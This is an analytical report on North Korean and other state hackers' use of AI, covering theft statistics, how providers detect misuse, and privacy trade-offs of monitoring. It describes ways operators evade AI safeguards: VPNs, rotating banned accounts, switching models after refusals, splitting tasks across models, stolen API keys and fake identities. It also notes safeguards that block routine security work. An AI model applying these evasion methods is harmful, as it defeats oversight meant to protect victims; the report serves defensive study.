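| Emerging (experimental use) | None |
| Expanding | Emerald Sleet |
| Accelerating | Diamond Sleet, Onyx Sleet, Pearl Sleet, Sapphire Sleet |
| Operationalized (AI throughout the group's work) | Coral Sleet, Jade Sleet, Jasper Sleet |

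Microsoft concluded that overall adoption was high, but that people still directed the operations and none had become fully autonomous.

How much a group uses AI is different from how much it gains from it. A group that used AI at every step to save an hour a week would gain less than one that used it for a single step it could not otherwise have managed. Onyx Sleet is only in the third stage, but Google's evidence suggests that it gained more from AI than most groups did.

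The ranking also depends on what Microsoft has been able to see. In a March 2026 podcast, the Microsoft analyst Greg Schlomer suggested that Jade Sleet was too bureaucratic to start using AI as quickly as the IT workers. Seven months later, Microsoft put Jade Sleet in the top stage. The group may have changed fast, but the sanctions monitoring team had already reported in 2025 that the group had ChatGPT and DeepSeek accounts, so Microsoft had probably missed some of its earlier AI use.

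Jasper Sleet, Microsoft's name for the IT workers, is hard to rank. Schlomer estimated that it has thousands of operators, who work in cells that choose their own tools and tactics. A single rank would be misleading if a minority uses AI all day and the rest hardly use it.

AI could add a lot even when people direct the work, since a manager whose staff work faster also gets more done. Microsoft's descriptions of how people and AI divide the work vary. Schlomer's colleague on the podcast was certain that attackers were already using malware written by AI from beginning to end. In a post the same month, Microsoft said that people still drove the writing of malware from end to end. Both could be true if a model writes every line and a person decides what the program should do, tests it and chooses when to use it.

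### What the groups could already do

North Koreans had done nearly all of this before they had chatbots:

| Activity | Before ChatGPT | What AI probably added |
|---|---|---|
| Getting remote jobs | Teams already placed workers under false names | Many more applications, in better English |
| Doing the work | One team kept an American client for eight years | Speed, and perhaps basic competence for weaker workers |
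| Fake job interviews | Similar campaigns ran from 2020 | Faster production of malware and company websites |
| Phishing experts and officials | Emerald Sleet used much the same approach for nearly a decade | Fewer language mistakes |
| Stealing cryptocurrency | Thefts since at least 2017 | Unclear |

AI has therefore mostly changed how much the groups can do. The same is true of Midnight Blizzard, the Russian spy group that automated its work with Claude. It had broken into government networks long before it used AI, but its AI agents sorted stolen data far faster than analysts could have read it.

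Schlomer identified a different bottleneck for the IT workers than Anthropic did. The scheme used to be limited by how quickly workers could build believable personas, and Schlomer thinks AI has removed that limit completely. This is easier to believe than the claim about training, because even the models of 2024 could easily write a CV and a cover letter. The huge number of applications from the team that Nisos infiltrated also fits Schlomer's view.

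Even when personas are easy to create, a team still needs people who can get through interviews and residents who will receive laptops. This may be why the FBI found teams recruiting more human helpers in October 2026, just as Microsoft was describing their heavy use of AI, though arrests of earlier helpers could also explain the recruiting. If a shortage of helpers now limits the scheme, better models will add little to its income until they can replace the helpers too.

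### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.46 billion, from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. It was then the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and Fortune (2025) called it the largest heist in history, ahead of the $1 billion that Saddam Hussein took in Iraq.

The thieves got in through the laptop of a software developer at an outside company whose platform Bybit relied on, according to *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year* (Gerut, 2026). Crystal Intelligence's *The 10 Biggest Crypto Hacks in History* (2025) describes the theft. Bybit kept the coins in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. The thieves manipulated the screens these people used to check transactions, tricking them into approving one that handed over control of the wallet. The thieves then made a test transfer of about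 $90, emptied the wallet a minute later and were swapping the coins within another 14 minutes. Five days after the theft, the FBI attributed it to TraderTraitor (Jade Sleet).

Crystal Intelligence doesn't mention AI in its account of the Bybit theft. Fortune (2025) wrote in December that North Korean IT workers at cryptocurrency companies had used AI to hide where they were, but it described the Bybit theft separately and didn't say that AI helped the thieves. TraderTraitor had access to commercial models and may have used one, for example to write to the developer, but this is only a guess.

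The Bybit thieves probably didn't need an AI model. In July 2024, thieves linked to North Korea had used much the same method to take $235 million from the Indian exchange WazirX. The Bybit thieves took six times as much, probably mainly because the wallet held more money. In May 2024, TraderTraitor stole $308 million from Japan's DMM Bitcoin after posing as a recruiter and sending a malicious coding test to an employee of the exchange's wallet supplier. Investigators also linked North Korea to the theft of $281 million from the exchange KuCoin in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

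AI clearly played some part in the Binance theft of October 2026, but the AI that Binance describes was its own. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the hackers staged a job interview, tampered with a program that developers use and exploited AI software that Binance runs internally. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the breach began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance found the software and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned a lot about the engineer's team.

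This resembles UNC1069's tampering with Claude Code, which also relied on a tool's popularity with developers. June was also when Jade Sleet posed as three fake companies, which makes a connection between that campaign and the theft a little more plausible. But Binance says it stopped 57 other North Korean attempts in 2026, so some were bound to coincide with a known campaign.

### Why yearly totals are a poor measure

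TRM Labs counts 100 North Korean thefts since 2017, worth $12.8 billion. Five of them account for $9.1 billion, which leaves an average of about $39 million for the other 95. A year's total therefore depends mostly on whether one of the giant thefts happened in it:

| Year | Total stolen | Largest theft | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $1.19 billion | DMM Bitcoin, $0.31 billion | $0.88 billion |
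| 2025 | $2.05 billion | Bybit, $1.46 billion | $0.59 billion |
| 2026, to 30 October | $7.4 billion | Binance, $6.36 billion | $1.04 billion |

The total grew sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while North Korean groups were adopting AI. Without each year's largest theft, it fell by a third and then rose to slightly above its 2024 level. The comparison is rough because the first two totals come from governments and the third from TRM Labs, which may count differently.

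North Korea's share of the world's cryptocurrency theft has the same weakness. TRM Labs puts it at 85 percent for 2026, up from 7 percent in 2020. Without Binance, the 2026 share would be about 44 percent. RYT9 reports that most of what North Korea stole in the first half of 2026 came from two attacks in April. A few large thefts also make up much of other thieves' totals. The Block's *From Bybit to GMX* (2026) estimates that the ten largest thefts by anyone in 2025 totaled $2.2 billion, and Bybit was nearly two-thirds of that.

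Giant thefts are so rare that even a large effect of AI could go unnoticed. Suppose a group breaks into ten companies a year, and each break-in has a 2 percent chance of becoming a billion-dollar theft. The group will have at least one such theft in about 18 percent of years. If AI doubles the number of break-ins, this rises to about 33 percent, so about two years in three would still pass without one. A group that never used AI would also have a record year occasionally.

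Changes in coin prices add more noise to the theft totals. The Bybit coins lost value within days of the theft, and the same number of coins stolen in another month would have produced a different dollar total.

Counting thefts avoids some of these problems. The sanctions monitoring team listed 31 thefts for 2024 and nine for the first nine months of 2025, although one would expect an increase if AI were letting the thieves rob more companies. But the team had less time to investigate and attribute the recent thefts, and its count leaves out those too small or obscure to trace.

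### Measures that would work better

Anthropic claims that AI lets one IT worker do several jobs. Counting the jobs each worker holds would test this directly, but none of the published cases includes that count. The closest figure comes from the Nisos team, whose operatives averaged three to four job offers each in about ten months. Some of those offers probably never became jobs, and there is no similar team from before ChatGPT to compare with. Investigators who seize a team's records could count the jobs each worker held, and might be able to do so for earlier years as well.

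The time from first contact to compromise is another useful measure. The best-known figures are for ARTEX, the AI hacking tool that two North Korean groups have adopted. *Chinese and North Korean hackers use AI testing tool in attacks* (Industrial Cyber Brief, 2026) says that campaigns sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours, while *Microsoft Says Chinese and North Korean State Hackers Are Now Running AI* (Faisal, 2026) says it sometimes took minutes. Neither gives a time for the North Korean groups alone, or for a skilled person attacking the same systems without ARTEX.

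Speeding up one step may also shorten an operation only slightly. The Binance theft came more than four months after the engineer's download. If AI had cut two weeks of writing messages and malware to an hour, the whole operation would have been about a tenth shorter. The larger benefit would be letting the same people run several operations at once, which is a reason to measure operations per person as well as how long each one takes.

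The available data on how often each approach succeeds can mislead. The Nisos team got one offer for roughly every 2,200 applications, but when applications take almost no effort, it makes sense to apply even for jobs that a worker has little chance of getting. AI could therefore lower the number of offers per application while raising the number per hour of work, which is what brings in money. Binance's 57 stopped attempts are also hard to interpret, because Binance can't count the attempts it didn't notice and there is no comparable figure for earlier years.

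Microsoft may have the best data for a comparison over time. Its analysts have followed Coral Sleet for about three years. On the March podcast they said the group's methods had stayed much the same until about six months earlier, when it sped up sharply, which they attribute to AI. Microsoft could publish how many new kinds of malware and attack it saw from the group each month, and the date when signs of AI first appeared in the code. AI can't have caused the increase if it began before that date. Even if it began afterwards, new staff or a new manager might still be the reason, so Microsoft would also need data on a group that adopted AI later. Emerald Sleet, which it ranks last, would be the obvious choice.

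## What misuse detection caught and what it missed

In every North Korean case where the first lead is public, that lead seems to have come from outside the AI provider's own service, usually as a tip or an internet address that investigators had already linked to North Korea. This suggests that providers are fairly good at recognising known operators but much worse at finding new ones, especially IT workers, whose requests resemble other users'. Nobody outside the companies can say how many accounts they missed.

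### The layers of detection

The simplest defence is to refuse connections from certain countries. OpenAI blocks North Korea, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, Iran or China. These blocks don't stop determined users, and the Chinese propagandists whom OpenAI described in June 2026 had connected through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. But a regional block also gives the provider a simple reason to ban somebody. In May 2026 Anthropic banned two researchers who were using Claude to study venoms and toxins, on the ground that they were in countries it doesn't serve, so it didn't have to establish what they intended. The same rule would apply to a North Korean who only wanted help with a web page.

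When somebody signs up, the provider can also compare the account's details with known indicators. This is probably how Anthropic automatically banned two of the four accounts from the fake-interview campaign. Matching is fast and works before the user sends a prompt, but it finds only people whose indicators are already known.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* lists classifiers, which score the content of conversations, alongside protections built into Gemini, such as training it to refuse. Both work best on requests that are plainly harmful no matter who makes them. One Iranian user built malware and phishing pages through 16 free Claude accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, according to Anthropic, but the safeguards were less consistent when the requests looked like ordinary web development.

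Examining many accounts together can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any single account, as it did with the Korean-language cluster. Anthropic also linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were writing software for a swarm of attack drones, although eight of the accounts were used only for ordinary freelance work.

Human investigators interpret automatic flags and also search for activity that no system was built to detect. Through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", Anthropic discovered a Chinese group that had spent nine months attacking Vietnamese telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic then set up automatic detection for similar activity, which may help it find later campaigns sooner.

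The last layer of detection is information from outside the company. Anthropic removed a Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Wagner mercenary group.

### What exposed each case

OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) describes a North Korean case that also began with an outside tip, from "a trusted industry partner". Activity on some of the banned accounts resembled Kimsuky's, and other accounts may have belonged to a group linked to APT38. The users asked for help with hacking tools and phishing, and showed an interest in cryptocurrency.

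While getting help with code, one user revealed web addresses that hosted malware security companies apparently didn't know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' products now reliably detect the malware. This protects potential victims even if the hackers have moved to another model. It is also a rare published example of an AI provider learning something about North Korean hackers that the security industry had missed.

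The table compares this with the other main cases. The dates are those of publication.

| Case | What first exposed it | How long it had run | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerald Sleet on ChatGPT (February 2024) | Microsoft's knowledge of the group's servers | Not published | OpenAI disabled the accounts; suspected members later used ChatGPT again |
| Suspected hackers on ChatGPT (February 2025) | A tip from an industry partner | Not published | Bans; security products now detect the malware |
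| IT workers on ChatGPT (February and June 2025) | Not published | Not published | Bans; similar campaigns appeared within about four months of the first |
| IT workers on Claude (August 2025) | Public reporting, then other companies' leads | Not published | Bans; Anthropic improved its indicator matching |
| Fake-interview campaign on Claude (August 2025) | Automatic checks, probably for known addresses | Nobody had sent a prompt | The operators abandoned their other accounts; the campaign continued |
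| Korean-language cluster on ChatGPT (October 2025) | Not published | Not published | Bans; OpenAI shared indicators with partners |
| UNC1069 and UNC2970 on Gemini (November 2025 and February 2026) | Not published | Not published | Google disabled accounts; UNC1069 later tampered with victims' Claude Code |
| HexagonalRodent on ChatGPT and Cursor (April 2026) | Expel's investigation | Expel described three months of theft | Cursor blocked the user |
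| Suspected Kimsuky members on ChatGPT and local models (August 2026) | Logs from servers used in attacks | Not published | No published ban |
| Russian spies on Claude (September 2026) | Not published | At least five months of AI use, perhaps not all on Claude | Anthropic disrupted the activity; it is unclear whether the group came back |
| Russian drone programmers on Claude (September 2026) | Anthropic's own investigation | Three and a half months at most | Bans |
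| Iranian naval handbooks on Claude (September 2026) | Not published | Not published | A ban; Anthropic informed the authorities |

The third column is the least satisfactory. Finding a hacker on the first day is very different from finding one after a year, but in both cases a provider can truthfully report that it banned the account. Companies must know when each account opened and when they closed it, so they could publish the typical gap without revealing how they detect anyone.

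The second column may exaggerate how much providers depend on outsiders, because a company has good reasons to thank partners publicly and keep quiet about its own methods. Investigators have also studied North Korean hackers for years, so they have more leads than they would for an unknown group.

By contrast, only two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report began with a tip. Anthropic found the other seven through its own detection or investigations. A user who asks for 50 posts that look like spontaneous public support has more or less described the deception, whereas a request for a working login page doesn't reveal any.

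### The study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

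The most common use was making tools. People used Claude to develop malware in 560 accounts (67.3 percent), and 574 accounts (69 percent) fell under the catalogue's wider category of developing attack capabilities. The tools Guru and colleagues mention include custom scripts and software for managing accounts automatically, so some may not be what most people would call malware. Far fewer users wanted help during a break-in, with 54 accounts (6.5 percent) using Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network.

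The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, adding points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from about 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. An account can score highly without a known victim, so this doesn't mean successful attacks increased by as much.

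The rise may not mean that attackers changed much either, since Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to it. But they also saw more requests that make sense only once an attacker is inside a network, which suggests that at least some of the change is real. Anthropic could test whether better detection explains the rise by running its early-2025 detection methods on accounts from early 2026. If the share of risky accounts still rose among those the old methods caught, that explanation would be much less plausible.

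Phishing fell by 8.6 percent between the two halves of the study, but attackers may have just moved it to a cheaper model. Even a weak model can write a decent email, so they have little reason to risk a Claude account on phishing. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is less cautious and takes the fall as a sign that attackers have moved on to more significant uses.

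A user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28), accounting for about 8 percent of its variation. A provider that focused its investigations on the most expert-looking users would therefore miss many of the accounts that Anthropic considers most dangerous.

### Who is missing from the sample

The 832 accounts are a subset of those that Anthropic investigated and banned that year. Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to identify the techniques, but they don't say how many accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in total. The sample could therefore include most of those accounts, or only a small fraction that may be very unusual.

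This way of choosing accounts leaves out some of the most successful detections, because an account banned before its first prompt has no techniques to record. It probably leaves out most IT workers too, since fixing an employer's website isn't an attack technique. Guru and colleagues also anonymised the data, so there is no way to tell how many of the 832 users, if any, were North Korean.

Mishcon de Reya thinks the data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing, because those attackers may deliberately choose another provider or an open-weight model. That seems right, although the Russian spies' use of Claude shows that capable attackers don't always do so.

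The most important omission is the accounts that Anthropic never caught. Malware is easier to recognise than a translated email, so people who write malware are probably overrepresented among the banned. Suppose 100 hackers use a model to write malware and another 100 use it only for translation. If the provider catches 50 of the first group and ten of the second, malware writers will make up 83 percent of its bans but only half of the hackers. The 67.3 percent therefore applies only to the accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe, not to hackers in general.

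When outsiders discover that a hacker has been using ChatGPT, as Genians did with the suspected Kimsuky members, OpenAI can check whether it had already banned the account. Over several dozen such discoveries, the share already banned would be a rough measure of how much misuse OpenAI catches and how much it misses. It would be only rough because outsiders, like OpenAI, tend to find careless people. No provider seems to have published this figure.

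### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic used the study to update its classifiers, aiming them at the techniques most common among the riskiest accounts. It is also developing ways to recognise agents that carry out many steps of an attack by themselves. On its most capable models, automatic safeguards now block some requests, such as those for ransomware. Security professionals whose legitimate work involves similar requests can apply to a verification programme.

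These safeguards also block legitimate users. Mishcon de Reya tested Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models, and found that routine security work triggered the safeguards, including work that would not help an attacker.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that none of its misuse cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. The safeguards may have kept hackers out, but they may also have sent them to other models. There is direct evidence of such a switch in a case of copying rather than hacking. Employees of the Chinese AI company Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model. According to Anthropic, they switched because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

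### Why an IT worker looks like any other programmer

None of these changes would help much in finding a North Korean IT worker. Suppose a programmer in Ohio and a North Korean posing as one both ask the model to fix the same broken payment form. A classifier that scores only the text must give both requests the same score, however good it is. The form is harmless in both cases, and the North Korean's request is a problem because of who receives the salary, which the code doesn't show.

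Malware at least gives a classifier something suspicious to find. An IT worker's employer actually wants the payment form to work.

Anthropic had a similar difficulty with the Russian procurement manager, whose supplier searches and requests for quotes it describes as "individually mundane". But the manager's briefings revealed their purpose, whereas an IT worker doesn't normally need to explain the scheme to get a web page fixed.

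Requests for invented references or cover stories are stronger signs of misuse, but many honest people show the weaker signs. A freelancer in Vietnam may have four clients, work American hours and ask for help with English. A provider that treated each of these as grounds for suspicion would wrongly accuse many freelancers.

### An invented example of false flags

As with the questions about defence salaries, the size of this problem depends mainly on how rare North Korean IT workers are among a provider's users. In an example with invented numbers, a provider has 10 million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to these workers. Its detector finds 90 percent of the workers and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everyone else.

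The detector correctly flags 900 workers. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,999,000 accounts, or about 10,000, so only about one flag in 12 is correct. The provider then checks every flagged account for a second, independent signal, which keeps 80 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones.

| | IT workers | Honest users | Share who are IT workers |
|---|---|---|---|
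| All accounts | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01 percent |
| Flagged by the detector | 900 | About 10,000 | About 8 percent |
| Still flagged after the second signal | 720 | About 100 | About 88 percent |

The second signal makes human investigation practical. If each account takes half an hour to review, one person would need more than two and a half years to review the first set of flags but only about ten weeks for the second. However, the provider misses 280 workers instead of 100. The remaining list still includes about 100 honest people, so banning everyone on it automatically would be a mistake.

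The result depends heavily on the two signals being independent. If the first detector flags people who seem to work at odd hours for their location, and the second signal is a disguised connection, many honest travelers will trigger both. If the second signal kept 20 percent of the false flags instead of 1 percent, about 2,000 honest users would remain, and only about one in four flagged accounts would belong to an IT worker.

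The rarity of the workers matters just as much. With 100 workers instead of 1,000, the original two signals would flag 72 workers and about 100 honest users, so most of the people flagged would be innocent even though the detector's error rates had not changed.

This helps explain why outside leads are so prominent in the North Korean cases. An email address that an employer has already linked to a fraudulent hire comes from evidence outside the person's conversations, so it is much closer to an independent signal than a second classifier's score on the same text.

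### Operators who come back

A banned user can open another account, so the provider may have to find the same person repeatedly. Four of the ChatGPT cases in the table may involve Kimsuky, but OpenAI hasn't said whether any of them involved the same people.

In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered under new identities. This is the best-documented case of a user returning after a ban, though it didn't involve a named sanctioned state. Another user, who produced fake news in Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

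Banned users who return are at a disadvantage because the provider already knows how they behave. After OpenAI banned a marketing company in the Philippines that was generating political comments, it used technical and behavioural signs to recognise several attempts to return. A return therefore does not always mean that detection failed. It would be useful to know whether the second account lasts as long as the first, but no provider has published this for a North Korean group.

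### Operators who use several models

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it was increasingly disrupting people who seemed to use more than one AI model. Some switched models after a refusal, and others gave each model a different job.

OpenAI's February 2026 report has a good example of work continuing after a refusal. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. OpenAI found out what happened next only because the user later returned to have ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model.

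A Chinese network of fake dating apps divided its work among three AI models. Claude wrote messages for invented women, a smaller model from another company suggested replies for the network's human workers, and a third model made pictures. Anthropic found that no single conversation showed the deception or how the apps made money. The other providers presumably saw even less.

TraderTraitor and the suspected Kimsuky members have also had access to several models, but there is no public evidence that either group divided its work to hide it. People often use several models because one is cheaper or better at a task. Even without intent to hide, the effect on detection is similar, because each provider sees only part of a group's activity.

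It isn't always clear which provider is answering a request. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude in July 2026. One of those customers was an IT operator working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. The operator had apparently chosen a Chinese model but received answers from an American one. Anthropic might therefore see some requests from people who never opened a Claude account, but those requests would arrive through fraudulent accounts that hide who is asking.

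Checks on new accounts can't find an intruder who uses stolen access. One hacker attacked European political parties for a month using only access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, and mixed the attack requests with the owners' own.

### Sharing between companies

Companies can fill some of these gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI noticed a banned user returning to run political accounts in Kenya and told Anthropic, which found a related operation on Claude and removed it. Anthropic gave details of the dating-app network to the other AI companies involved.

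Much of this sharing seems to happen directly between investigators. A more formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. According to its *FMF Information Sharing*, members signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes guidance and test data that came out of the agreement, on prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful cyber and biological work. It also mentions plans to try sharing with AI companies outside the Forum.

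These products are useful, but they are not the same as one company telling another that a particular account belongs to a North Korean. The Forum has published no North Korean case that its members solved this way, though they may have solved some privately.

The companies have a more obvious commercial reason to cooperate against copying. In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company Alphabet announced plans to share information through the Forum about Chinese attempts to steal their technology, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026). The plan doesn't cover North Korean IT workers, but it could help against them indirectly, because the reseller networks that supply accounts for copying can also supply other customers whom a provider has tried to exclude.

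Legal uncertainty may be discouraging companies from sharing information. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for those that do. It also recommended involving cybersecurity specialists, whose threat intelligence is more mature. The North Korean cases support this advice, since Microsoft, Google's investigators and smaller security companies had often identified the operators' servers and addresses before an AI provider found their accounts.

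Sharing works less well when the companies don't trust each other. DeepSeek probably has information about TraderTraitor's accounts that would help OpenAI, but Anthropic has publicly accused DeepSeek of copying Claude on a huge scale. The three companies seem unlikely to exchange lists of suspicious users soon.

Shared leads can also be less independent than they look. If a security company wrongly ties an address to North Korea, and two AI providers then ban accounts that use it, three companies will seem to agree because of one mistake. In the invented example, the second signal removed 99 percent of the false flags because it came from separate evidence, whereas a copy of the first company's list would have removed none. Companies that share an indicator should therefore also share where it came from, so that the next investigator can tell whether it is new evidence.

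## Account monitoring and the privacy of ordinary users

To find a few North Korean accounts, a provider has to examine data about millions of people who have nothing to do with North Korea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all store conversations and scan them for misuse, and their staff can read some of them. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI built systems that look for misuse across many of a business customer's conversations at once. These systems should help against hackers who spread an attack over many requests. They will probably help much less against North Korean IT workers, whose conversations look ordinary and whom Anthropic found through outside leads. To find these workers, a provider may gain more from checking email addresses and payment records than from storing more conversations.

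### What the companies keep, and for how long

Anthropic and OpenAI keep a consumer's conversations until the consumer deletes them, while Google deletes them automatically after a set period. The table draws on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (as of July 2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (updated 27 March 2026), and the rules OpenAI set out during its legal dispute with the New York Times. OpenAI's privacy policy of 5 March 2026 has the same 30-day rule, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents.

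| | Claude | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Conversations the company may keep longer | Up to 2 years if its systems flag them | Longer for legal or security reasons | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them |
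| Other long-lived data | Safety scores for flagged conversations, up to 7 years | Not specified | Some data for security and abuse prevention, with no fixed limit |

A safety score is a classifier's rating of how likely a conversation is to break the rules. Anthropic can keep the score for five years longer than the conversation. If the classifier wrongly flags somebody in 2026, the score could still be on file in 2033, after Anthropic has deleted the text needed to show the mistake.

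Flagging can also affect whether Anthropic trains on a conversation. Anthropic tells users that it won't use their chats for future training if they turn off model training. But ConductAtlas quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that makes an exception for conversations flagged for safety review. A user who relied on the shorter explanation could easily miss this.

Google's notice shows that a provider can learn a lot about users without reading their conversations. Google collects device identifiers, subscription details and a general location, which it can work out from an IP address or from the home and work addresses in a Google account. Investigators can match this kind of data to a known North Korean operator.

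### When staff can read conversations

Software checks far more conversations than human reviewers do. ConductAtlas reports that in June 2026 OpenAI revised its privacy policy to explicitly permit monitoring all submitted content for fraud and misuse, though this doesn't mean that an employee reads all of it.

Google's human reviewers, including contractors, read a subset of Gemini chats. Google unlinks a chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. A user can turn off activity saving, which cuts storage to 72 hours and stops Google from using new chats for training unless the user sends feedback. Google can still have people review those chats to protect itself, its users and the public.

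Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026), which is about business customers, describes the company's strictest controls. By default, no employee can read the conversations the company stores under that policy. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. The log should deter employees from reading conversations out of curiosity, but it doesn't show whether the flag was reasonable.

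### Business customers who want nothing stored

Many companies put confidential code, medical records or legal documents into these models and don't want the provider to keep a copy. OpenAI normally logs business requests made through its API (the interface that programs use to reach its models) and keeps the logs for up to 30 days. It can approve a customer for zero data retention, which means it checks each request for misuse but doesn't store the prompt or the response.

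Providers can still keep some data under zero data retention. In June 2026 Anthropic was still keeping its safety classifiers' results for customers with this arrangement, and could store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises customers to ask about logs, metadata and safety signals too.

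On 9 June 2026 Anthropic started requiring data from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. It argued that some attacks, such as state-sponsored espionage, become visible only across many requests. It had expected the rule to be "unpopular", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*. Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, and Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models.

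OpenAI offered an alternative, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026). The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across the conversations. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity, but its staff can't see the text.

Anthropic announced a similar system two weeks later in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, and let eligible customers use the affected models without storage until the system was ready. It entered public beta in November, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Its alerts go to the customer's security team and contain no prompts or responses.

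Alerting the employer could work well when a North Korean has a job at a genuine company and uses the company's Claude account. Unlike Anthropic, the employer knows which employee was logged in, where it sent the laptop and what identity documents it has on file. However, Anthropic designed the system to find serious misuse, such as hacking and stolen credentials, so an IT worker who only fixes the employer's website would not trigger an alert.

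If the customer is a North Korean front company, the alert goes to the suspects. This is probably rare, because both providers decide which customers are eligible. OpenAI would at least learn the type and severity of the problem. Anthropic's announcement mentions only alerts to the customer, so it is less clear what Anthropic would learn.

OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag, but it must first notify the customer in writing. The notice is fair to honest customers, but it also warns guilty ones that their content may be read.

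Consumers don't get these protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans. Anthropic designed its own system with more than 100 organisations, including the largest American banks. A freelance programmer in Vietnam is much more likely than a bank to resemble a North Korean IT worker, but has less privacy and no security team to respond to an alert.

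### How Clio studies use in aggregate

Anthropic has another way to look for patterns, called Clio, which its researchers described in December 2024. It shows what groups of people use Claude for without showing an analyst their conversations. It works roughly like this:

1. A model reads each conversation and notes general features, such as the topic and language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other personal details.
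2. Software groups conversations with similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and a short description for each group, again without personal details.
4. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.
5. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

An analyst might learn that many people ask for help with website forms, but not who they are or what they typed.

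Clio can find misuse that nobody thought to look for. In September 2024 it helped Anthropic discover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompts. Clio might similarly reveal a group of users inventing references for job applicants.

Clio would be much less useful for finding a North Korean who is already employed, because it would group that person's coding questions with those of many honest programmers. A team of ten with a very unusual habit might also go unnoticed, since Clio drops small groups to protect privacy.

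Anthropic also uses Clio to find its classifiers' mistakes. Clio showed that the classifiers had sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted feedback on their CVs and programmers with ordinary security questions. A detector for North Korean IT workers could easily make the same mistakes, so Clio might be more useful for protecting honest users from such a detector than for finding the workers.

Clio protects users' privacy from Anthropic's researchers more than from its safety team. If a group's description suggests a violation, authorised safety staff can trace the group back to individual accounts and review them.

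### Would identity checks keep North Koreans out?

A provider could ask users for a passport instead of inferring who they are. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued ID from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. One person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

An identity check makes it difficult to hold many accounts. The user who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news in Bangladesh would have needed documents from many people. A check could also stop a careless hacker who has no false papers, and make it harder for banned users to return.

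North Korean IT workers are unusually well prepared for identity checks because their scheme depends on passing them. The workers in the Chapman case used 68 stolen American identities to get jobs. Employers can interview a candidate several times and still hire an impostor, so a photo of a passport and a short video would probably not stop the better teams. OpenAI also saw operators researching how to get past live video checks.

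A facilitator weakens the identity check even more. An American who buys an AI subscription for a North Korean, as the FBI says some do, can show a genuine passport and then hand over the password. To notice that someone else is using the account, the provider would still have to monitor it.

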